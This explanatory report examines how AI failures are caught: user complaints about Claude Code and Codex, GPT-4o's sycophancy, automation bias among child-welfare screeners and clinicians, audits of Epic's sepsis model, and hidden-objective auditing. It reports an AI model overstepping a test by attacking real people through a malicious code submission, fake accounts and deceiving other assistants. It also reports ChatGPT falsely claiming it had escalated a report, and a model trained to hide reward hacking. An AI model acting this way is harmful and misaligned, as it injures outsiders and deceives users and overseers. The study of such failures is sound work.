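Anthropic also describes the idle sessions as a corner case, but they were normal for Willison, a developer. Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when writing *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and estimated spending more time in them than in fresh ones. Even a skilled engineer who seldom leaves a session idle overnight would have little chance of encountering this bug.

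The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, it removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a model passes 70% of its tasks and testers give the old and new versions separate sets of 500 tasks, the two scores will typically differ by about three percentage points through luck alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point drop at the usual 95% confidence level, testers would need about 3,700 tasks for each version, or fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks. Thousands of customers using the tool all day run far more trials than that, but without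 a controlled comparison.

Outsiders' measurements differed widely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. This figure combined defects, security problems and completion rates, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 3%, which concerns a single instruction. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode in which the newest Claude model introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 50% and 51% for two older models. Because these tests compare different models, they are weak evidence that Claude Code declined in March.

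### Why ratings misled and specific complaints didn't

Users' complaints about GPT-4o revealed a failure that ratings had missed. A trial group rated an update favourably, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI withdrew it after users described fawning replies, even where agreement made no sense. The sycophancy probably raised the ratings instead of lowering them, because people give a thumbs-up to replies they like at the time, and sycophantic replies are pleasant to read.

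OpenAI had also trained the model on the same kind of rating. During training, a reward signal makes replies that score well more likely, and this update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI then judged the model partly by users' thumbs ratings in the A/B test, which made the test poorly suited to detecting a fault that such ratings had helped to create.

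Sycophancy was already a known risk. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 study by Anthropic of preference models, which predict human ratings during training. These models often scored a convincing sycophantic answer higher than an accurate one that contradicted the user. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and the company's written principles discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

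Average approval ratings can hide users' disapproval of rare but dangerous replies. If one reply in 1,000 endorses a dangerous plan and every user who receives one gives it a thumbs-down, overall approval falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A slightly warmer tone in ordinary conversations could easily outweigh that. In practice the drop could be even smaller, because users with dangerous plans may be delighted to have them endorsed.

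The trial also counted how often people came back, and according to The Decoder, the winning version won because users returned more often. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson saying that return visits show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

In March, a month before the update, OpenAI's researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had published findings that gave reason to doubt that more frequent use meant a better model. They had surveyed more than 4,000 users and asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. The people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used it most. Heavy use may be a result of loneliness as well as a cause, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough.

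When OpenAI gave some red teamers early access to a more humanlike voice, they began thanking the chatbot, and at the end of testing they told it "I'll miss you." This helped prompt the researchers to study emotional attachment. The voice turned out to make no difference, so the testers' behaviour had revealed a real problem but suggested the wrong cause.

In its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since said it will block a release based on testers' judgments even when the A/B test results look good.

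The Claude complaints were more reliable because the faults made the product worse at jobs people were trying to finish. Programmers could compare the tool with how it had worked the week before, and many could check whether their code ran. They could also describe symptoms engineers could trace, such as a Thai greeting in an English answer or a usage allowance that ran out too soon. Anthropic says it was ultimately able to find and fix the faults because people used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples.

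Some users investigated the problem themselves. Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, in which the model opens a file or runs a command. She found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first to editing it first. According to InfoQ, the postmortem did not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms closely matched the causes Anthropic found. Her analysis gave the developers a pattern to test, as the structured reports did in the earlier crowdsourcing experiments.

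Users may become worse at noticing such faults as they hand over longer jobs. One Reddit user, quoted by InfoQ, said that a person working alongside the tool sees a drop in quality immediately and can correct it, but in an automated process the error may only show up three tasks later.

### Telling a fault from ordinary grumbling

Companies receive complaints even when nothing has changed, and Anthropic says in both of its accounts that the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation. Suppose a product normally draws 1,000 complaints about quality a day, and people affected by a bug complain ten times as often as everyone else. A bug that affects 0.8% of users raises the total to 1,072, which could pass for ordinary daily variation. If it affects 16%, the total is 2,440. These complaint rates are invented, but they show how user reports could be nearly useless in early August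 and hard to ignore by the end of the month.

Some complaints contain little to investigate. One poster on OpenAI's forum, in *GPT 5 & 5.1 (and 5.2) Codex quality degrading*, began with "Maybe it's me" and described vague, superficial answers that took five minutes. In another thread, *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a reply from OpenAI asked the user to reproduce the fault in a new chat, send feedback from inside the tool and give support the session ID so that the fault could be traced. Those steps would help with many faults, but a new chat would have hidden the Claude Code bug, which appeared only in old sessions.

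OpenAI's investigation of complaints about Codex is a useful test of whether user complaints can be wrong. Reports that Codex was getting worse increased in the weeks around the release of a new model in September 2025. OpenAI's staff saw no immediate evidence of a decline in their own use or in the main product figures, but they assigned some of their best engineers to investigate full time. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that they found no large fault that would explain a steady decline.

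Investigators found several small problems in Codex. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug made the model switch languages mid-answer. When a conversation grew too long, Codex replaced it with a summary, and each further summary made the results worse. People were also using this feature more and connecting more outside tools to Codex. Users could therefore have been right that results had got worse, even if the model itself had not changed.

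The complaints about speed and OpenAI's measurements can both be right, because OpenAI timed the system's responses rather than the whole job. Users said that tasks took much longer than expected, while OpenAI found that response times had improved overall. In a few of the sessions that users sent in, the engineers saw the model retrying tasks and waiting longer each time.

Users were less reliable when they guessed at causes. Many suspected that Anthropic was rationing computing power. Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand, and traced the complaints to bugs and design decisions. But a wrong guess about the cause is a poor reason to dismiss a report. Nolan writes that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong with Claude Code and that users were largely to blame. Some customers said they felt "gaslit".

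We can't estimate from these cases how often complaints are right. Companies choose which failures to explain in public, and they have more reason to explain one when many customers are angry and the fault is already fixed. They seldom publish postmortems about complaints that staff investigated and rejected, or about faults that nobody outside noticed. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites a similar caution from Steven Adler, who used to lead safety work at OpenAI, that companies' disclosures about themselves tend to reflect well on them.

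*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incident records from Microsoft's cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automatic monitors reported the rest. In other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%.

| | Reported by people | False alarms from people | False alarms from monitors |
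|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI services | 38.3% | 6.6% | 11.0% |
| Other cloud services | 13.7% | 4.8% | 3.8% |

For generative AI, people therefore raised proportionally fewer false alarms than the monitors did. But "people" includes engineers as well as customers, so the figures don't show that customers were this accurate. The 6.6% also covers only reports that somebody had turned into incident records, and it would presumably be much higher for raw complaints.

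The monitors performed poorly partly because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. Most of the serious incidents were slow service or failed deployments, which monitors can in principle detect. But in 14.5% of the serious incidents, the service ran normally and returned a bad answer or filtered content wrongly, and users often had to report the problem. Reports from people took longer to resolve. Staff had to reassign 14.3% of them to another team, compared with about 9% of the monitors' reports, which usually name the failing service.

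### What users report in reviews and surveys

App stores hold a huge number of unsolicited complaints. In *My AI is Lying to Me*, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025) collected three million reviews of 90 AI apps from 2022 to 2024. They used keywords to narrow these to about 20,000 that seemed to describe false or nonsensical output. Two researchers then read 1,000 of the filtered reviews and found that 350 clearly reported such an error, so 65% of those they read were false alarms.

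The paper also gives a prevalence of 1.75%, which is 350 divided by 20,000. This is too low as an estimate for the filtered reviews because nobody read the other 19,000. It also doesn't measure how often the apps fail, since most people who see an error won't write a review.

Of the confirmed reports, 38% concerned wrong facts, 25% nonsense or irrelevant answers, and 15% invented details. The researchers checked whether each review described an error, but they could not check the original conversation, so a review would still count if the user wrongly believed that the AI had a date wrong. People are also unlikely to report a false answer they believed, so the reviews mostly contain errors that users could recognise.

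Users have an advantage in spotting failures that depend on what they said earlier. In *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a study of AI companion apps, users complained in reviews that they had to keep repeating things to their companion. One wrote, "It forgets my whole persona's details." A tester who reads only the latest reply may see nothing wrong with it. It seems quite likely that the developers already knew about the memory limit and had accepted it, but the reviews don't show whether they did.

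Surveys can reach people who would never post a review. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) asked 63 students about false output they had seen, and 58 gave meaningful answers, which the researchers divided into 152 comments. Only 4% of the comments blamed the student's own prompt for being too long, incomplete or vague. The survey helps show what students notice, but it has no false-alarm rate because it relies on their memories of past conversations.

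### What support staff might know

A brief search found no study that tested how well an AI company's support staff predict failures, though one may exist. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary software, where researchers have tried to predict which complaints customers will escalate to management.

Montgomery, Damian and colleagues worked with IBM on *Customer Support Ticket Escalation Prediction using Feature Engineering* (2020). They interviewed support analysts about the signs they watched for, such as a customer raising the severity of a problem or waiting longer than usual for a reply. They used these signs as inputs to a model that predicts escalation and tested it on more than 2.5 million tickets, about one in 267 of which had escalated.

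The model caught 87.36% of the escalations, but only 2.79% of the tickets it flagged had escalated, or about 35 false alarms for every correct warning. IBM accepted this because its analysts preferred checking extra tickets to missing an angry customer, and the model still cut the number they needed to check by 88%.

A comparison within the study suggests that the analysts' knowledge improved the model's predictions. When the researchers gave the same kind of model IBM's raw ticket data, without the signs they had developed from working with the analysts, it caught 79.04% of escalations and raised about 64 false alarms for each one. Not all of the improvement is due to the analysts, because the researchers did much of the work of turning their remarks into useful measurements. The comparison is also an indirect measure of the analysts' foresight, since the study doesn't report how accurate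 their own guesses were. The researchers' prototype did let the team enter its own estimate of each ticket's risk beside the model's. Publishing those estimates with the outcomes would have provided a rare direct measure of how well support staff predict escalations.

Escalation is also a poor measure of product failure. A customer can escalate a ticket over a slow reply even when the software works correctly, and an AI system can harm a customer who never complains. IBM often escalated all of a customer's open tickets when only one had caused the trouble. The test also used each ticket as it stood just before it escalated or closed, so the accuracy figures may describe predictions made with almost no lead time.

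The evidence for AI products is mainly anecdotal, and the best-known case is discouraging. Over several weeks, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no background in advanced mathematics, that he had made an important mathematical discovery. When he realised it was false, he told the chatbot he needed to report what had happened. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, ChatGPT claimed it would escalate the conversation for review inside OpenAI and repeatedly assured him it had, though it had no means of doing so. Brooks then contacted the support team directly and received several automated messages.

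Adler analysed the case and was troubled by how support had handled it. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Adler advises staffing support teams with trained experts. The case shows how an unusually detailed user report can fail to reach anyone able to learn from it, though one case can't establish how OpenAI's support staff usually respond.

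The volume of messages alone would make this hard. OpenAI has estimated that around 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Its chief executive has put the number of weekly users at 800 million, which would make that about 560,000 people. If one in 100 of them wrote to support, staff would receive about 5,600 such messages a week, mixed in with questions about passwords and bills. Some would be complaints, and others would be thanks, like the emails of March 2025.

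Support staff can understand a fault well and still fail to get anyone to act, as Fujitsu's did with the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was not an AI product. An AI company could find out what its support staff know with little effort. Each month it could ask them to list the problems they expect to grow, then compare the list with the faults engineers later confirm.

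## Workers who must act on an AI system's output

Support staff usually hear about a failure from someone else, but a social worker or radiologist who uses an AI system sees its output directly and has to decide whether to act on it, often before anyone can know whether it is right. Rejecting a wrong output is detection rather than foresight, but it can still prevent the harm. Findings on how often professionals reject wrong outputs vary widely between studies.

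### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that scores each report from 1 to 20. It uses records of the family's contact with child welfare, the courts and health services to predict whether a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

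After the launch, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The accident allowed a rare test, because showing screeners wrong scores on purpose would have been unethical. The study covered 11,802 reports and excluded those the county was legally required to investigate. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

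The screeners paid attention to the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have received the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%, while their overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%. But they didn't follow it blindly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Even when the tool understated a high-risk family's removal score by more than 12 points, they were as likely to investigate as when it displayed the mandatory label.

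They were not as good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those the tool labelled mandatory by mistake. Some of the mislabelled families may have needed a visit anyway, since a correct score of 17 is still high and the caller may have described something alarming.

The "correct" score is only what the model would have produced with the right inputs, so a screener who agreed with it was not necessarily right about the child. Investigators' later findings provide a partial check. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues report in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022) that the county's investigators don't see the score, so the score is unlikely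 to have swayed them.

The study doesn't show that the screeners noticed the fault itself. A screener who hears a frightening allegation and sees a low score can overrule the score without suspecting the database. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the values it was using, but they add that this display might have discouraged screeners from checking the original records.

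### What the screeners knew

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners could correct scores because they still had the original records, had time to read them and had learned to do the job without a score, but the researchers couldn't test these explanations. Kawakami and colleagues later spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors in the same office, and saw how much the screeners also learned from the phone calls.

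In one case the score seemed to be high because of a father's records, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another the score was low, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative who was not part of the calculation. Screeners also recognised "retaliation reports", in which parents fighting over custody repeatedly report each other. Each report can raise the score, whether or not the child is in danger.

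A worker can override the tool without having caught an error. The tool predicts events over the next two years, while the screeners mostly care about whether a child is safe now. A supervisor who dismisses a high score for a 15-year-old truant may be right that the teenager is in no danger, and the tool's prediction of removal may also be correct. Similarly, GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that the screeners' decisions reduced the racial disparities in the tool's scores, which may make the decisions fairer without making them more accurate forecasts.

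*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides better evidence that such judgment protects children. It reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in another county. Teams of about five social workers could see the score for a random selection of the 4,681 families in the trial and were free to ignore it. Children in the group with visible scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

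The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the tool led them to discuss things it didn't measure, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm would probably have done worse on its own, though they couldn't test this because letting it decide alone was legally and practically impossible. The trial measured the benefit of combining people with the tool but didn't count how many wrong scores the teams caught.

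### Radiologists who followed wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when available information contradicts it. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each looked on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

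In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without AI. The table shows how often wrong advice changed the readings in each experiment.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right advice | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong advice | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
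|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments. The very experienced readers of brain scans weren't swayed at all, but each group supplied only 30 of these readings, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune.

The mammogram figures probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that real systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's care depended on these readings. The experiment also compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. The correct suggestions presumably contributed to the readers' success rate of around 80%, so the wrong ones probably did less harm than the full drop suggests.

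Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

This is the closest parallel to a hospital assistant that leaves an allergy out of a summary, though reading a summary is a very different task. If a nurse noticed 39% of missing allergies instead of 90%, her chance of catching the failure at least once in 500 uses would fall from slightly above 4% to about 2%.

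In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Automation bias may therefore have less to do with special trust in machines than with how people take advice when they are unsure.

### Doctors who consult a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial that tested whether doctors trained to use AI critically are still misled by its errors. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included judging a model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

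Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those given some recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The 73.3% includes the three cases with sound advice. If performance on those was unaffected, the errors reduced scores by about 23 points in the cases where they appeared. Because every participant had received the training, the trial can't show whether the training reduced the harm.

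A model's own mistakes may be easier or harder to notice than planted ones. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used real mistakes. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations and could change their own. Over the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their errors and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

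The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 decisions (65%) where they had been right at first and the model was wrong. They did so in 8 of 23 decisions when they thought at least one citation supported the wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. The physicians judged the citations themselves, so a persuasive wrong answer may have made its citations look better than they were.

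Still, it was sensible to rely on the citations. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions. The model was right 93% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation, and 66% of the time when they didn't. A physician who trusts well-supported answers will usually benefit, but will accept many of the errors that look well supported. Refusing all advice would avoid all of the model's errors but lose the gain in accuracy.

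Workers who agree with an AI system's wrong advice would sometimes have made the same mistake without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, studied 13 family doctors over 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the AI assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion, and 38.8% of the time if the assistant ran unseen in the background.

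The difference wasn't statistically significant, and one of the study's authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. But the 38.8% suggests that the same cases often mislead both doctors and models, and a second reader prone to the same mistake can't catch it by checking more carefully.

### Why some workers catch more errors

The hotline screeners had information that the model lacked. They heard the caller and could read the original records, including those that the faulty queries had turned into zeros. The radiologists had only the image and their own knowledge, which may be why experience mattered so much.

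*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a general review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did slightly worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Grimon and Mills attribute their more favourable result partly to the fact that the social workers had access to information that the algorithm didn't have.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people also defer more when advice is harder to check. The laboratory experiments with non-experts suggested the same.

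Having more time probably helps workers catch errors, and one Allegheny screener admitted to following the tool more "if you're in a hurry". But the planted errors still misled the physicians in Pakistan, who had an average of more than 12 minutes for each case and conventional reference material.

A worker who catches an error must also be free to act on it. The approval rule did not stop screeners and supervisors in Allegheny from leaving about a third of the "mandatory" cases uninvestigated. When Kawakami and colleagues visited, though, workers knew that an internal team discussed their overrides at monthly meetings, and some said they had agreed with the tool against their own judgment. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation, but while a researcher watched, the same screener switched a recommendation from no investigation to an investigation because the score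 was high, explaining, "I have to recommend it".

In the records, this kind of compliance looks the same as automation bias, even though the worker may have recognised the error. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that Dratsch thinks automation bias would decrease if users felt accountable for their own decisions. In Allegheny, some workers felt accountable for agreeing with the tool, which had the opposite effect.

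Feedback on outcomes should make people better at judging when to trust a system, but none of these studies isolates its effect. Child welfare teams also get uneven feedback. If they don't investigate a report, often nobody visits the family, so they may never learn that a low score was wrong.

A warning attached to a particular answer can partly make up for missing information. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and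 the traffic light, and the traffic light would fail if all the models made the same mistake.

Workers may also lose the ability to catch errors. Four of the nine screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had never done the job without the tool, so they lacked the practice that De-Arteaga and colleagues thought important. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before AI became routine and 22.4% in the three months after. The mix of patients may have changed, so this is only an early sign that skills decline.

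The hotline and the laboratory differed in nearly all of these respects, and the hotline decisions affected real children, so we can't yet tell how much each condition contributes.

### From one wrong output to a kind of failure

A screener can reject a single score by knowing something about one family, but predicting a kind of failure requires knowing what the families with wrong scores have in common. The screeners seem to have known this for retaliation reports. They could say which families the tool would score too high and why, and their explanation fits the model's documented use of past reports. However, they learned this by using the tool, and no one checked how often the scores for such families were too high.

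In principle, somebody could have foreseen this problem before the launch. The designers knew that the model would count past reports, and screeners presumably knew that feuding parents report each other, but as with the yellow circuit boards, nobody had put these facts together. The county then made the connection harder to see by telling screeners little about how the model worked, because it feared that they would manipulate the inputs.

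The screeners investigated anyway, by leaving a relative out of the calculation and running it again to see how the score changed. They also made a game of guessing scores in advance. Kawakami and colleagues say the guesses were often accurate but give no count. Some of the workers' general beliefs were wrong. For example, they thought that a report with more people in it always got a higher score, but additional children lowered it. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs and could not explain it.

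The guessing game comes closest to testing workers' foresight, but it tested whether they could predict the score, not whether they could predict if it would be wrong. No study seems to have asked workers, before their employer introduced a system, to write down how it would fail, and then checked their predictions.

Estimating how often a system fails is harder still for one person. Sánchez notes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and so can't judge a model's accuracy across a population, as happened with Epic's widely used sepsis model. If a manufacturer promises an error rate of 5% and the real rate is 10%, a clinician would have to check nearly 200 outputs against the correct answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level.

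Workers' impressions of how often an AI system errs are a poor substitute for a count of its errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment on a simple classification task, 93% of participants who had been told that the AI could err reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. Those who noticed errors estimated the error rate at 24.4% on average in the warned group and 20.5% in the other, but individual estimates typically differed from these averages by about 15 percentage points.

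People paid by AI companies to rate and label outputs see far more of them than any nurse or screener does, and looking for faults is part of their job. But no sound study seems to have compared their predictions with failures in real use. Raters may struggle to judge whether a chatbot broke a rule, as NIST's annotators did. They may also lack the information that helped the hotline screeners. For example, someone who rates a patient summary without seeing the notes can't tell that an allergy is missing.

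## Audits and outside evaluations

An auditor with a year of hospital records can count how often a sepsis model is wrong, which no single clinician can do. Auditors have less reason than the developer to want a favorable result, and they can use a definition of failure that the developer didn't choose and run the same test on several companies' products. But they don't work with the system every day, and they often see only what the developer agrees to show them.

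### A sepsis model that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, meaning the model had a 76 to 83 percent chance of scoring a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it.

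In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, about 7% of the cases.

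The model used antibiotic orders as an input, which likely explains part of the gap. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a high score after the order is accurate but adds little to what the doctor knows. Epic had also compared the scores with something other than a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The Michigan team could choose a stricter definition because it had the patient records and didn't have to defend the product.

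The 2021 figures are out of date because Epic released a second version in November 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. The 2026 study evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version beat the first at all four, and its AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 was in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had measured itself. The researchers set the alert level at each site so that the model would catch 60% of the cases they tested.

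| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded from the test | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% | 42% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% | 48% |

The excluded patients met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against using scores for such patients. The last column counts them as missed, which lowers the share caught at Michigan from 60% to 42%. A buyer who saw only the AUC would not know about this gap.

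The table also shows why one audit's results can't be applied to every hospital. A score of 14 triggers an alert at Michigan, while Emory needs a threshold of 37 to catch the same share of cases. Outside tests of the first version had varied even more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's original claim may therefore have been about right at some hospitals.

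The Michigan audit detected the problem rather than predicting it, since the model was already in use when the researchers tested it. The problem also continued after the audit, and in August 2025, four years after the study appeared, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of the model.

### What access to a model adds

Outsiders could test Epic's sepsis model without looking inside it, because the model scores each patient and the hospital later learns who had sepsis. A language model is harder to audit this way because its worst behaviour may appear only in conversations that nobody has thought to try.

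Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) made a model with a known flaw for their experiment *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. During training, a program called a reward model grades a language model's answers. The researchers gave their model documents describing quirks that reward models supposedly have, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate in them. They then trained it to exploit some of these quirks and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited quirks that the training had never rewarded, so it had apparently learned to please the reward model in general.

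Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with a model, without knowing about its hidden objective. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, looked for concepts in the model's internal activity and tried to provoke odd replies. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the objective.

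This is the most direct evidence that access matters, but it is limited. If access made no difference and exactly one of four equally good teams failed, it would be the team without access a quarter of the time. Planting the flaw left documents in the training data that were easy to search for, while a flaw that arises by accident may leave nothing so easy to search for. Real auditors also don't know whether there is a flaw to find.

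### Two laboratories test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards turned off, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse, including planning terrorist attacks and making drugs, much more readily than its own models did. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's models in most of the tests.

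OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. They seldom gave false answers but were less useful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more of the questions and got more of them wrong. The comparison showed that developers face a choice between fewer answers and more errors. A company that tests only its own models might regard either drawback as unavoidable in a good product.

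OpenAI responded that GPT-5, released before the results were published, was less sycophantic, made fewer false statements and was harder to misuse. It already knew about some of the problems, since it had withdrawn a flattering version of GPT-4o in April. The exercise is therefore better evidence of how the models compared than of what their developers had overlooked. Each company also used tests it had developed while working on its own models, which may have favoured those models. Neither company checked the results against real use.

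### The UK government's test of Claude Mythos 5

For the July 2026 hacking test, AISI told Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI counted 19 such runs in 122 attempts by all the models it tested, according to its incident report, quoted by Willison.

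The worst run was the attempted supply-chain attack, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) reports that nobody was harmed and that it has since improved its security and monitoring.

AISI discovered the misconduct by accident, when its test of hacking skill went wrong. It then investigated the cause, which auditors are well placed to do. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the task in a simulation from just before the attack and changed the model's notes on its earlier work. They inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples.

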